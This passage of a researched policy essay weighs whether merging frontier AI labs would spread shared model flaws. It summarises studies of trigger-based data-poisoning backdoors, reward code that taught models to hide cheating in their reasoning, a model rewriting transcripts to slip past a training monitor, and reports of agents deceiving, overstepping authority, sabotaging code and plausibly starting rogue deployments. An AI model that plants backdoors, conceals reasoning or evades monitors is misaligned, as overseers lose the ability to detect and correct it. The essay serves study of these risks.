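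An attacker can also plant a flaw in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much bad data this takes. They tried to give models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

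The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 were at every size. For the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data.

A merged project would probably train on more data than any single lab does now, but these results suggest the extra data wouldn't weaken the poison's effect. The evidence is limited, since 13 billion parameters is small by frontier standards and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

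Some backdoors fade with further training on clean data. In another test, such training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The rate varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, and they couldn't explain why.

Poisoned data on the public web could reach several companies, so a merger would add little to that danger. It would add more to the danger from private training data. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate one. Today a compromised contractor's data reach only the labs that hire it, but a merged project could use them to train every frontier model in the country. Anthropic has defences against poisoning but says it can't definitively rule it out.

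### Mistakes in the scoring of models

Developers can damage their own models through training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. If training penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, during one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable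 run without the error, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small, and Google didn't use it for any product.

A similar mistake at Anthropic affected three models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that in about 8 percent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (practice tasks that earn rewards), a technical error had exposed its reasoning to the code that computes those rewards. The error was confined to tasks involving computer interfaces, office work and some science and engineering. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets.

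According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the error. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier, separate error that also affected Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it.

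Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, guesses that many teams were writing training tasks at once and nobody was responsible for checking them all. A merged project would have even more teams feeding one pipeline. Redwood also warns that if developers start training later models on an affected model's reasoning, those models could inherit the habit of hiding things. But one of its researchers doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do.

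The labs' separate pipelines limited the damage. Anthropic's faulty code did not affect OpenAI's models, and Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. But separation did not stop Google from making the same kind of mistake in its own code.

### Whether a dangerous aim would spread unnoticed

None of these cases involved a model with a dangerous aim of its own. Users noticed the goblins, and the student models in the number experiments named their favourite animal when asked. A dangerous aim would have to affect a model's behaviour in many situations, survive further training and stay hidden from people looking for it.

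The traits in the number experiments can be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when its opening instructions were the same as in training. With no opening instructions, the figure was 12.9 percent, close to the 8.9 percent before training. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead. But Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in a small Pythia model by training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

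Another reason for doubt is that people have used Anthropic's earlier models very widely without finding a coherent dangerous goal, which the company considers some evidence that its pipeline doesn't tend to produce one. This argument depends on each model being much like the last, so Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger step up in ability than previous releases. Anthropic has also deliberately trained misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal process didn't readily make a model subtly or consistently misaligned. However, it ran those experiments on much weaker models.

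Anthropic also tested the monitoring it uses during training, which caught about 90 percent of a set of realistic cheats. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite transcripts of the detectable cheats for up to ten rounds, about 40 percent of the cheats fell below the threshold for a serious alarm. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models to beat the monitor.

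*Beyond Owls* shows that backdoors can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. This is more concerning because ordinary tests can miss a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Testing the teacher may not reveal how much it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups showed about the same preference for bears, but the first passed on much less of it.

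Researchers have shown that a hidden behaviour can pass down a line of models if someone deliberately puts it there, which is relevant to the fear of planted loyalties. They haven't shown that a model would also conceal an aim that arose by accident and pass it on to later models. The plot of *AI 2027* assumes something close to this, which goes beyond the experiments.

### How quickly a fix spreads

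A single pipeline can also spread a repair. Once OpenAI had found the cause of the goblin references, it removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, which should help every later model. Five labs with the same fault would each have had to find it. In a merged project, a fix would reach all the country's new frontier models. The project could also replace the old models on its own servers, whereas PHP's developers had to wait for thousands of server owners to act.

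A fix can arrive too late for the next model. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the goblins to their source, so it had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid them. More serious faults can take longer to repair. Anthropic needed several months to develop remedies for its models' blackmail.

A developer can sometimes remove a flaw by going back to an earlier version. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o within a week because it had a less flattering version to return to. Going back doesn't help if the earlier version has the flaw too, and in a merged project, every usable model might have it.

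A bad fix would spread as quickly as a good one. Google's penalty, meant to discourage cheating, made the model's reasoning look cleaner while its solutions got worse. If a merged project made that mistake in its main pipeline, all its new models would seem to improve together. Google could identify the problem partly because it had a comparable run without the error. A merged project would need to keep training such comparison models even when they seemed a waste of chips.

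## Do models from separate labs fail independently?

A country with several labs can compare one lab's model with another's, or switch to the second if the first turns out to be flawed. Neither helps much if both models have the same flaw. Ordinary software has the same problem, and an experiment from the 1980s shows how easily separate teams make the same mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

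In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and a colleague proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together once in a million runs. Airbus used a two-version system to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner.

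In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million more cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs for a case differed from those of a reference program.

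Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that two or more would have failed together on only about 127 cases if the failures had been independent.

The shared faults turned up at both universities, even though they were 3,000 miles apart. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact mathematics but can disagree when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of 180 degrees, and forgot that the angle could also be zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others,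 and so lead different people to make the same error.

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also said their own experiment had turned up very few identical faults. About five years after their first results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed at the same time. Two programs whose faults look unrelated can still fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, written using a method close to the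 one the critics preferred, and also rejected independence.

Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs still reduced the average failure rate from about 700 per million cases to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40.

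### AI agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 requirements to five AI coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the entry test.

More than half of these programs never failed in a million cases. Even so, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller.

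Using a different agent helped only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases 65 percent of the time if they came from the same agent and 55 percent of the time if they came from different agents. However, none of the Codex programs that passed the entry test failed, so at least one company's tool avoided a fault that several others shared.

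Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but mostly on its own, so the other two members of a trio could outvote it, and no trio failed more than 419 times. Voting worked badly against the shared mistake, because two members with the same fault outvoted the third. About two-thirds of the trios never failed, but the rest failed 416 times on average, usually for this reason.

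### Agreement on wrong answers

One program about missiles is too narrow to show how alike models are in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on much broader tests. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered questions that usually had ten options. Two models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time there, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance.

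Coming from the same company increased agreement modestly, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added another 8. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Kim and colleagues' fitted formula predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on 60 percent of their shared errors, rising to 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed.

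If that trend continued up to AGI, separate labs' models would be most alike when a country most needed them to differ. The trend may not continue, and it concerns only which wrong answer models give. Better models make fewer errors, so two of them could give the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both miss and still rarely miss the same question.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement may not all have been error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected had far fewer second chances than if the firms had judged applicants independently.

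### The effective number of independent models

A group of models with correlated errors gives less protection than its size suggests. The effective number of independent models is how many truly independent models would give the same protection. A common formula for it comes from averaging. Suppose each of *N* models makes an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is then *σ*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. For independent models it would be *σ*²/*N*. The group is therefore worth

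*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. This equals *N* when *ρ* is 0 and 1 when *ρ* is 1.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to four families of small open models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM). The models chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. Copies of the same model sometimes gave different answers, because language models pick their words partly at random, but their errors still had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten copies are therefore worth about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent models. Between models of different families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten models worth about 2.2 independent ones.

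The table applies the formula to smaller groups as well.

| Correlation | Three models | Five models | Ten models | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.40 (different families) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 (copies of one model) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Three labs with a correlation of 0.40 would thus count as 1.7 independent models, and going from three labs to ten would add only another 0.5. Having two or three lineages instead of one therefore matters more than having ten instead of three.

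Begin and colleagues had ten copies of a Llama model bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. The market's predictions were correct 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2 percent. Using forty copies instead of ten did not improve the market's accuracy.

Much of the correlation between copies came from preference training, in which developers train a model towards whichever of two answers people, or another model, preferred. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Most developers use some form of preference training, but these figures are for copies of the same model and don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

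A merged project could recover some of this variety. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and the effective number rose to about 2, nearly as high as for a mixture of Llama and Qwen. But assigning roles changes only the instructions, so all the copies would still share any flaw in the weights.

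### Evidence from the leading companies' models

The Llama and Qwen models in that experiment were far smaller than a frontier model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from the three companies that a merger would be most likely to combine. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each estimated the probabilities of 568 events that people had forecast on the website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to only 1.2 independent models.

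That number probably overstates how much the models had in common. Spiro measured error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. If three forecasters give an event a 40 percent chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 60 points, even if 40 percent was the best estimate anyone could have made. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that were hard to predict.

Other tasks give very different results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared where models fell short on 62 tasks. Eight models' shortfalls had an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the eight. In Spiro's forecasts, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74, so a correlation measured on one kind of work may be a poor guide to another.

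### When every model fails

Even accurate pairwise correlations don't show how often all the models fail at once, which matters a great deal for redundancy. Suppose three models each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But the same failure rates and correlations also arise if there are four equally likely outcomes, in which either one of the three models fails alone or all three fail. In that case, all three fail together one time in four. If the four equally likely outcomes are instead no failures or any one of the three possible pairs failing, the rates and correlations are again the same, but all three never fail together.

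Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for any group of three or more models, correlations between pairs can't determine how often the whole group fails together. He then tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model built from every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent.

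Chen explains the gap by supposing that there are some questions no model can answer correctly, and that the models fail independently on the rest. Such questions set a minimum rate of joint failure that adding models can't reduce, as the shared cause did in the earlier calculation for three labs. If they make up 5 percent of the questions, even a hundred models will all fail on that 5 percent.

The format of a test's questions can hide such failures. Chen gave models 79 difficult science questions, both with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, there were 10 questions that no model answered correctly. When many models take a multiple-choice test, one may guess the right answer by luck, so the leaderboards Kim and colleagues used are poorly suited to finding questions that every model fails. However,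 seventeen problems and 10 questions are small samples, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

Chen's results on company boundaries agree with those of Kim and colleagues. On a mixed set of tests, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

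### Which differences reduce shared errors

If models from different companies are not much more independent than models from the same company, governments and labs would need another way to tell which models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose one based on file compression. Compression programs save space by finding repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers compressed alone.

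The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. To remove the effect of models using the same characters, they scrambled the order of the text and subtracted what the scrambled versions could explain. They then tested whether pairs of models that differed more after this correction shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

Tieman and Markou scored shared error on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The score fell by almost half, from 0.167 among the least different pairs of models to 0.086 among the most different. It hardly varied with how much the models' answers differed in meaning (0.141 at one end of the range and 0.139 at the other). Two models can evidently say different things about a request and still be prone to the same errors.

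Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. The study only compared existing models, so it can't show that deliberately building a model that writes differently would reduce shared errors. If the link holds up, a government could use such a test to check whether two labs, or two teams inside a merged project, were producing models that really differ.

### The choice of baseline

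All these measurements compare models' agreement with the level expected if the models were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the results depend heavily on how researchers define independence. They reanalyse the data from the study of 350 models, which Garg also co-authored.

Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If all questions were equally hard, independent models would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. Now suppose both models always answer the easy half of the questions correctly, and each answers 60 percent of the hard half correctly. They still score 80 percent overall and fail independently on each hard question, but they are both wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 percent of all questions. A researcher who ignored difficulty would find twice as many joint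 failures as expected and conclude that the models were alike.

When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, the correlations on Helm shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. But adjusting for difficulty can also hide correlation. Researchers judge a question's difficulty by how many models miss it, so if the models all share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, these appeared uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged as they added other companies' models for comparison. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

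The cause of a joint failure often doesn't matter to someone relying on redundancy. Knight and Leveson argued in 1986 that when a system is in use, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". If every lab's model turns out misaligned because alignment is very hard, the country has no sound model, just as it would have none if the labs had all copied the same mistake.

The best response depends on why models fail together. If the cause is a common method or dataset, a lab that tried something else might succeed, and a merger that imposed one method would remove that chance. Keeping several labs adds less if the problem is hard for everyone, and the country would then do better to spend more on the problem itself. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data aren't yet enough to tell which explanation is right.

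### From wrong answers to misalignment

Test errors are only indirect evidence about misalignment, because a wrong answer usually shows a lack of knowledge or skill, whereas a misaligned model may be able to answer correctly. A model that planned to deceive its developers could score full marks on every benchmark. Two models might also make the same errors in geometry but have learned different aims from their training.

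Models' aims could be more or less correlated than their test errors. Aims may depend on small details of a lab's reward signals, as OpenAI's goblins did, which would make the labs' failures more independent. But if reinforcement learning on difficult tasks tends to produce models that seek power or cheat, every lab that uses it could get the same result. Labs can also make the same mistake separately, as Google and Anthropic did with their models' written reasoning.

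More testing may not show whether models from separate labs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Knight and Leveson could run the programs in their experiment a million times, but a handful of labs will each build their first AGI only once, so nobody will have a million earlier attempts from which to estimate a correlation.

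The studies are evidence against multiplying the labs' separate chances of failure to estimate the chance that they all fail. Nearly every study of language models finds more joint failure than its baseline predicts, and the evidence on misalignment gives no reason to expect full independence there. The choice between one lab and several therefore probably matters less than multiplying would suggest.

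### What the labs have in common

Models from separate labs can fail together because the labs build them in similar ways. Spiro suggests three likely causes of the correlated forecasts: text from the same public internet, similar training on human feedback, and similar network architectures. He doesn't try to separate their effects.

Models trained on the same data can fail together even when everything else about them differs. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study several models trained on one dataset. If the dataset contains no examples of some rare kind of case, the models may all fail on it, and retraining them on the same data won't help. Suppose a dataset has a 10 percent chance of missing what a model needs. The chance that three models all lack it is 10 percent if they share a dataset, but only 0.1 percent if their datasets are independent.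 Retraining does help with failures that come from random choices made during training, so a merged project could guard against those by training its model more than once. To guard against gaps in its data, it would need new data, as would separate labs that had all copied the same web pages.

Methods spread between labs through published papers and through researchers, who often move between the leading companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Researchers who move bring good safety practices with them, but also habits and assumptions that nobody at either company may think to question. A merger would increase this overlap by putting everyone under the same managers and working on the same codebase.

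The labs also depend on the same chip industry. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design different AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones for all three. A war or earthquake in Taiwan could therefore slow every American lab at once. This common-cause failure would disrupt the supply of chips, but it is unlikely to give two models the same bad goal.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, creates a more direct link. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists distillation, overlapping public data and common test suites among the reasons why a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence. It recommends measuring the correlation between models directly, and again whenever a developer updates one. It also warns that models will miss a mistake in the specification they all work from, however many models there are. If every lab trained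 its models towards the same wrong idea of good behaviour, the models could all meet that standard and still be unsafe.

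## Do separate labs catch each other's failures?

Labs that share many weaknesses can still protect one another if one lab's tests find faults that another's miss. A competitor has the skill, and often a commercial reason, to look for faults in a rival's model, but it usually lacks the access it needs.

### What a competitor can see

A rival lab can run the same test on its own models, which helps show whether an odd result is specific to one company. It can also use its own model to grade the answers, which helps because AI judges tend to overrate models from their own developer.

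But a competitor normally sees only what a paying customer sees. It can't inspect its rival's training data, unreleased models, or logs of how models behaved inside the company. For example, no competitor could have noticed when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, because Google never put that model into a product.

How many flaws a rival lab catches depends on which models it can examine. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's own tests miss 20 percent of dangerous flaws, and a rival would catch half of those if it could examine every model. Then 10 percent of dangerous flaws would get past both labs. But if the rival can examine only public models, and those contain 30 percent of the missed flaws, it would catch half of that 30 percent, and 17 percent of all dangerous flaws would get past both labs.

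### The 2025 exchange

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

| OpenAI's tests | What they measured | How the Claude models did |
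|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Slightly better than o3, and well ahead of the other OpenAI models |
| Jailbreaking | Whether a disguised request gets past the model's safety training | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts when it can't look them up | Refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions |
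| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or works against them | Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3, but Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned, and OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

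Each company tested for things the other had emphasised less. OpenAI pointed out how often Claude refused to answer, which reduced its errors but made it less useful. Anthropic's tests included whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior", which OpenAI described as outside the areas it prioritised. But OpenAI also said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. If so, the exchange mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew, though OpenAI had an obvious incentive to say this about its own faults.

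The tests didn't transfer perfectly between companies. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found while trying to make particular models break their instructions. Claude's high score may mean only that its weaknesses are different. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

The exchange also left out most of what an outsider would want to see. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public service, so it could read their answers and reasoning but not examine their weights or training. By the time the results came out in late August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which was newer than any model in the exchange.

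OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted labs to keep testing their rivals' models. But Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access to its models in a dispute over terms of use. A lab that needs a competitor's permission to test the competitor's models can lose that permission for reasons unrelated to safety.

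The two companies don't appear to have published a second exchange of this kind. Labs still test competitors' models on their own initiative. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. This testing needs no agreement between companies, but it covers only the models a competitor can already use.

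Voluntary arrangements may also be getting weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This counts against Hadshar and Davidson's hope that competition will make labs more careful.

### Evaluators outside the labs

Independent evaluators can sometimes see more than a competitor can, because a company risks less by showing them its secrets. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an American non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI.

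Several companies shared non-public models and information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity.

METR (2026) also reported that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which made up much of the evidence from the 2025 exchange. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents.

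Governments also have evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give models with few or no guardrails to CAISI, and Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024.

All three evaluators could outlast a merger, but their position would change.

| Checker | What it can examine | Why it would look for faults | After a merger |
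|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | Public models | To win customers and protect itself | No longer exists in the same country |
| METR | Public models and whatever companies share | Assessing risk is its purpose | Continues if the project lets it in |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public models and whatever companies share | Britain would suffer from a failure too | Continues if Washington agrees |
| CAISI | Models that companies have agreed to provide | Its job is to advise the US government | Continues, under the same government as the project |
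| Second team inside the project | Potentially everything | Depends on how the project rewards it | Would have to be set up |

Evaluators would also have fewer models to compare. METR can now notice that one company's agents behave better than another's and ask why. With one project, it would have only that project's models, and perhaps weaker ones from abroad. Evaluators don't train frontier models, so they couldn't supply a replacement if they found the project's model unsafe.

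### Why the United States built a second bomb laboratory

The Manhattan Project left the United States with one laboratory for designing nuclear weapons, at Los Alamos in New Mexico. In 1952 the government added a second, at Livermore in California. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) says that Livermore's purpose was to compete with Los Alamos by pursuing different designs. A second group of experts would be less likely to share the first group's blind spots. Manhattan Project physicist Edward Teller and others also thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb.

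According to *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993), Teller and the Air Force pressed for a second laboratory after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for Los Alamos, resisted. The physicist Ernest Lawrence offered an inexpensive way to settle the dispute. His laboratory at Berkeley already had a group of young physicists who had done well in a 1951 nuclear test, and a site at Livermore, a disused naval air station where it was helping to build a giant particle accelerator.

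Livermore opened with 123 people, a projected budget of $600,000 and no precise mission. At first it was meant to support Los Alamos as well as explore new ideas. Its designs produced far less energy than expected in the tests of 1953 and 1954, and some observers called them "fizzles". The National Academies treats the failures as a sign that Livermore was taking a fresh approach, while Hacker also points to inexperience. Livermore took about three years to become a credible competitor to Los Alamos, which is a reason to doubt that a merged AI project could quickly create a rival once it was in trouble.

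Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. These produced smaller warheads and better safety features, and each laboratory borrowed from the other. In at least one famous case, one laboratory also caught the other's mistake. Livermore had developed and begun to test a concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos showed that it wouldn't work.

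### Review without nuclear tests

Until 1992, US nuclear weapons designers usually found out whether a design worked by exploding it. The country carried out 1,032 nuclear tests, so its laboratories had less need to check each other's calculations. After testing stopped, the laboratories depended much more on review. This later period is the closer parallel to AI, because nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would try to take over if it had the chance.

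Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer programs and different models of the underlying physics. If their results are similar, both labs have more confidence in them. If the results differ, they try to find out why, which has settled some long-running disagreements about how plutonium behaves. Two AI labs that had copied each other's tests would gain little from comparing results this way.

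A scheme that began in 2008 makes this checking routine. Each laboratory's director asks a team at the other laboratory to assess the weapons the director is responsible for. The team uses its own methods and reports to that director without going through the original designers. The designers can respond, and the director uses both accounts in an annual letter on the state of the weapons. Since 2003 the law has also required "red teams" with members from all three weapons laboratories, including Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts. These teams challenge a design team's assumptions.

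Review takes a lot of effort. Each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them purely internal. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately re-examined the same warhead in a project that took several years. The laboratories then replaced this procedure with smaller reviews because it seemed too cumbersome.

Some of the best catches came from people outside the American laboratories. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who hadn't worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error in a safety system that Sandia's internal reviews had missed. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages. Both cases suggest that a checker doesn't always have to be a direct competitor, which is encouraging for evaluators such as METR.

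### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies judged peer review at the laboratories to be "healthy and robust". They recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams with different methods, so that each could still check the other. They also called for clearer written rules on review and for more outside experts at Sandia.

The evidence is weaker than the verdict suggests. The committee found few cases in which review had led to a major change of course. It said this was because the designers are good and usually get things right, and because preparing for a review often leads them to find their own mistakes. It found no clear example of review missing a problem, but without nuclear tests, an error that both laboratories shared could go unnoticed. Many of its examples also came from the laboratories, which had an interest in showing that the system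 worked.

The committee was much more worried about design competition, which it called "not robust". There had been no full competition since 1992, and within about a decade nobody at the two laboratories would have hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear weapon. The committee recommended regular competitions to build prototypes that would never enter service. By the same reasoning, a second team in a merged AI project that only reviewed the main model might gradually lose the skill to review it well, so the project would have to let that team train models of its own.

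Competition can also make review harder. In a study of a replacement warhead in the 2000s, each laboratory criticised the other's design in a large meeting in front of defence officials. Both designs improved, but the meeting left lasting resentment between the laboratories, and Congress cancelled the programme. The 2008 scheme avoids this problem because no funding depends on the result. That makes it easier for reviewers to be candid, but it also gives them less reason than competitors would have to look hard for flaws.

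### What the redundancy cost

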